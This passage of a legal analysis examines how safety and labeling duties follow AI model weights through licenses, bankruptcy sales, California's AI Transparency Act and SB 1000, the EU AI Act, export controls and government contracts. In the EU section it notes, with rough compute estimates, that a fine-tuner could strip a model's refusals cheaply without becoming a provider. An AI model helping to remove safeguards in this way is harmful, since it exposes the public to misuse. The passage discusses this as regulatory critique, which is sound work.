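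German courts have disagreed about how far a seller's obligations pass to a patent's buyer. In 2019 an appeal court in Düsseldorf held that a FRAND declaration binds the buyer even if the buyer makes no declaration itself, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *The non discriminatory prong is essential to FRAND evaluation* (2019). All the parties appealed, as Klos (2019) reported in *Unwired Planet and Huawei appeal Düsseldorf judgment*. In a different case, *FRAND defense II* (2020), the German Federal Court of Justice held that people who use a patented invention generally can't raise objections against a new owner that they had against the previous one, although existing licenses remain protected. The new owner had made its own FRAND declaration, so the court did not have to decide whether a previous owner's declaration binds a buyer who makes none.

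These promises are most at risk in bankruptcy, because a trustee wants the highest price and buyers pay more for assets without obligations. In 2011 the insolvent Canadian company Nortel proposed to sell about 4,000 patents "free and clear". The National Research Council reports that the IEEE and several companies objected, and that the winning group, which included Apple and Microsoft, agreed to honor Nortel's commitments. The objectors used the standards and had lawyers watching the sale. If A went bankrupt, M's potential victims would probably not know about the sale, so T or another organization would have to object for them.

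In Kodak's bankruptcy sale, the promises Kodak had made to standards bodies passed to the buyer only if they counted as interests in property under bankruptcy law. If a buyer of M obtained the same wording, A's safety promise might not pass to the buyer, because it is doubtful that anyone has a property right in the weights.

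## Laws that attach duties to a model

A legislature can impose a duty on whoever builds, modifies or hosts a model, without deciding who owns the weights or who accepted a license. Such a duty can apply to A itself and can stay in force after E buys the company. California first tried combining public law with private licenses, through a statute that required developers to include certain terms in their licenses.

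### California's rule on hidden labels

The California AI Transparency Act deals with labels rather than dangerous capabilities. It requires developers of systems that generate images, video or audio to put a hidden, machine-readable mark, called a latent disclosure, in the output. The mark identifies the developer, the system and version, the time of creation and the individual item. The Act doesn't require marks in text, so suppose for now that M generates images.

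The legislature passed the Act in 2024, to take effect on January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed that date to August 2, 2026. The version that took effect that day applied to developers with more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that a developer had to require its licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add the mark. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled the mark had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

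The last part made up for a weakness in licenses, since revoking B's permission does little if B never needed it. The Act itself required B to stop, and government lawyers could ask a court for an injunction.

### The objection to compulsory revocation

While the legislature was considering amendments in SB 1000, GitHub, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla objected to the revocation rule. They argued that open source licenses are permanent and irrevocable, so a developer that had used one could not revoke it as the law required. NVIDIA's April 2026 license is also irrevocable and would have raised the same problem.

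Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, disagreed. He pointed out that the GPL ends automatically when someone breaks its terms, and that permissive licenses let distributors add terms of their own. He also considered the argument moot because none of the widely used AI systems was free software.

Kühn is right that rights under the GPL can end, but they end when someone violates the GPL, and deleting a labeling function doesn't violate it. He relies on section 12, under which a distributor that cannot convey a work while satisfying both the GPL and another legal duty "may not convey it at all". On that reading, everyone would have to stop distributing the model, which is close to what the companies feared. His point about permissive licenses is stronger, although a developer that adds a labeling duty to the MIT license is no longer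 offering the standard MIT license.

The final amendment avoided most of this dispute. SB 1000, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, became law and took effect on September 30, 2026, less than two months after the original rule did.

| | August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over a million monthly users | Anyone whose system is publicly accessible in California |
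| License | Must require the licensee to keep the labeling function | No required term, but the developer must notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| When the developer knows of a breach | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Terminate the license or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report which |
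| Stated remedy against the licensee | Injunction and legal fees | $5,000 per violation, plus legal fees |

A developer with an irrevocable license can now send a notice instead of terminating it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the change as replacing revocation with notice, repair and reporting. The license now serves to inform people of a duty that the statute creates.

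### B and C under the current Act

B publishes a fine-tuned version of M that Californians can download. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post about the bill, argues that anyone who does this has produced a publicly accessible system and owes every duty in the Act. The Act covers whoever "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system, which supports that reading. On that reading, B must keep the mark working even if A's license is void. It must also offer a free tool for checking the mark, but can direct users to somebody else's.

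Suppose B learns at noon on a Monday that C has altered B's version so that it no longer adds the mark. B has until noon on Thursday to end C's permission or send a notice. If B sends the notice at the last moment, C has until noon the following Monday to restore the mark or take the system down, and to tell B which it did. If C doesn't report, or admits that it did neither, B must report C to the state's attorney general. A has the same responsibility for C only if C is also A's licensee, which it would be under GPL-style direct licensing but might not be under a chain of separate agreements.

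The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation. For a developer the Act covers, each day counts as a separate violation, so B could owe $50,000 if it acted ten days late. The daily rule doesn't mention licensees, so C could argue that it owes only $5,000 for the same delay, unless its changes to the model made it a covered developer too. A single $5,000 penalty would matter little to a large hosting company. SB 1000 also removed the express right to an injunction against a licensee, though California's general unfair competition law might still provide one.

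Under SB 1000, a developer has to act only if it knows that an identifiable licensee broke the rules, and it has no duty to monitor anyone. The trade group TechNet had complained that the bill made model developers police downstream companies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The knowledge requirement answers much of that complaint, but it also gives developers a reason not to look for violations. A journalist or outside group could still trigger the duty to act by sending the developer proof of one.

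The Act doesn't affect D, because D offers nothing to the public and A can't identify D. It applies more easily to E. If E buys the company, A still produces M and has to label its output. If E buys only the weights and offers M unchanged, E could argue that it never produced the system.

### The sites that host weights

From January 1, 2027, a site that offers weights for download to Californians may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. The duty applies to both free and paid sites, and The Build notes that it has no size threshold, so it would cover a university's mirror as well as Hugging Face. It would also cover the mirror where D found M, whether or not the mirror's operator had accepted A's license.

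The Build expects sites to respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian visitors, or a requirement that uploaders vouch for their models, because a site with over a million models can't check each one by hand. That requirement would resemble the license check Toscano suggested for uploads, but with a legal penalty.

It is harder to tell what the Act requires of open weights. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but people who have the weights can delete the labeling step in an afternoon. The Build concludes that either the Act's exception for what isn't technically feasible covers open weights almost entirely, or California has made publishing them illegal. The first reading is more likely, since the exception introduces the whole duty and the legislature gave no sign of wanting a ban. Under that reading, A would have to supply the best mark it could,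 and B would break the Act by deleting it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task. The provider is usually the developer that first offers the model in the EU. It must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

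B's legal position depends mainly on how much computing it uses to modify the model. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and limits the new provider's duties to the modification, so B would document its own training but not A's.

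Suppose M is now a language model with 7 billion weights, and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

1. A used 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10^23.
2. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^23.
3. B fine-tunes M on a billion tokens of medical text, which takes 4.2 × 10^19 operations. That is one five-thousandth of the threshold.
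4. To become a provider, B would have to train M on more than 5 trillion tokens.

If B doesn't know how much computing A used and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. The first figure would apply to M, and B would reach it at about 790 billion tokens, which is still far more than most fine-tuning uses.

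The threshold spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it's a poor measure of danger. B could train M to stop refusing dangerous requests with 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each, which would take about 8.4 × 10^16 operations, 2.5 million times less than the threshold. Deleting the weights that support a model's refusals takes no training. B could therefore remove A's safeguards, and C could host the result, without either becoming a provider. Both might still have duties under other parts of the Act on finished AI systems.

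### Safety terms and the open source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open source models from preparing the technical documentation and the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

Under the Commission's guidelines, most restrictions disqualify a model from the exemption. A developer loses it by limiting the model to research or noncommercial use, forbidding redistribution, or requiring a separate license once a product reaches a certain number of users. Llama 4's license sets that threshold at 700 million users, which would disqualify the model even without the license's other terms.

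The Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward safety terms. They allow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, nondiscriminatory criteria. A ban on attacking infrastructure would probably qualify. Meta's ban on using Llama 4 to operate critical infrastructure might not, because it applies even to careful operators, and OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice might not, because it applies even to thoroughly tested models. The Open Source Initiative's definition, which most programmers use, makes no exception for safety restrictions, so a license could be open source under the guidelines but not under that definition.

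This gives developers a modest reason to write narrow safety terms and keep them separate from commercial ones. That reason doesn't apply to the largest models, which can't qualify for the exemption under any license.

### Export controls and published weights

American export law comes closer than any license to creating a duty that follows a movable thing from one holder to the next. The Export Administration Regulations can apply to American goods and technology wherever they are, so a foreign company that received controlled technology may need permission to send it to a third country, even if it promised the original exporter nothing.

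In January 2025 the Commerce Department applied this system to weights. Its rule required a license to send a closed model's weights to most countries if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Other restrictions, such as those on helping foreign weapons programs, don't depend on the rule.

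The 2025 rule exempted open-weight models from the start. The regulations generally don't cover published technology, meaning technology made available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. This exception is practical, because once anyone in the world can download M, requiring a license to send it to one country would achieve almost nothing.

The Constitution provides another reason. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, since people can't read them, but a developer ordered not to publish a model would certainly raise it.

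If A lets anyone download M but forbids them to share it, as AI2 planned for its high-risk models, M may not meet the definition of publication, and export rules could still apply to it. A flow-down clause is a milder restriction, but the definition doesn't make clear whether a model released with one counts as published.

### When the government is the customer

Governments can also weaken a developer's restrictions. In January 2026 the U.S. Defense Department ordered its buyers to add terms allowing "any lawful use" to AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

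The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, published a similar draft clause for comment in March 2026. The clause would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and taken priority over the vendor's commercial terms. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's policies.

Under such a clause, C could not sell an agency access to B's version of M without permitting uses that A's license forbids. C would have to ask A for a waiver, offer a different model or break one of its two agreements. A ban on illegal attacks would still apply, because the clause covers only lawful uses, but many of the bans developers have written also forbid lawful uses.

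A would have little recourse against the agency even without the clause. When the federal government infringes a copyright, the owner can generally claim money but can't get an injunction, and A would first have to show that it had a copyright.

### Should statutes replace license terms?

Henderson and Lemley think "statutory provisions, not private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer ways to prevent misuse. But they doubt that private terms are enforceable, and they worry that the terms discourage honest research, restrict competition and give companies something like a copyright in material that nobody should own. They criticized California's original Act for relying on such terms, and the amendment of September 2026 moved the Act partway toward their position.

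A statute can protect researchers better than a license can. Someone who tests how easily M's refusals can be removed may violate a license that forbids weakening them, and must rely on A not to object. A legislature could forbid publishing a model with its safeguards removed and exempt people who report their findings to the developer. A company could write the same exemption into its license, but it has an interest in deciding which researchers qualify.

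Statutes can also change the duties attached to copies already in circulation, even if the license was irrevocable. SB 1000 applied immediately to developers that had released their models years earlier.

The main argument for licenses, which McDuff and colleagues also make, is that they can be put in place faster than laws. California's Act took about two years to come into force and then needed rewriting within two months. Z.ai drafted its security review for GLM-5.3 in time for a release planned only weeks ahead. But its clause left "affiliates" undefined, so some of the time legislatures spend on definitions is useful.

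Licenses also apply across borders more easily than state laws, though the difference is smaller in practice than on paper. A's terms apply in every country where someone accepts them, while California can act only where it has some connection to the conduct. But A needs a local court to enforce its license against a company abroad, and California can reach a foreign developer through the sites that offer its weights to Californians.

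Free speech is a more serious obstacle to legislation in the United States. The Assembly committee's analysis reports that courts blocked two Californian laws on deceptive election material. One restricted the distribution of such material, and a federal judge rejected it under the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to remove the material, and it failed because of a federal statute that protects online platforms. A ban on using a model to deceive voters could face the same First Amendment problem if it covered satire or political argument. A duty to add a factual label is safer because courts are generally more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

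A private license can restrict more speech than a law can, because the First Amendment limits governments and not companies. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man recover damages from newspapers that had promised not to name him as a source and then named him. A could therefore probably hold B to a promise not to make election deepfakes, even if the state couldn't forbid them. But if a statute required A to demand that promise, B could argue that the restriction came from the state.
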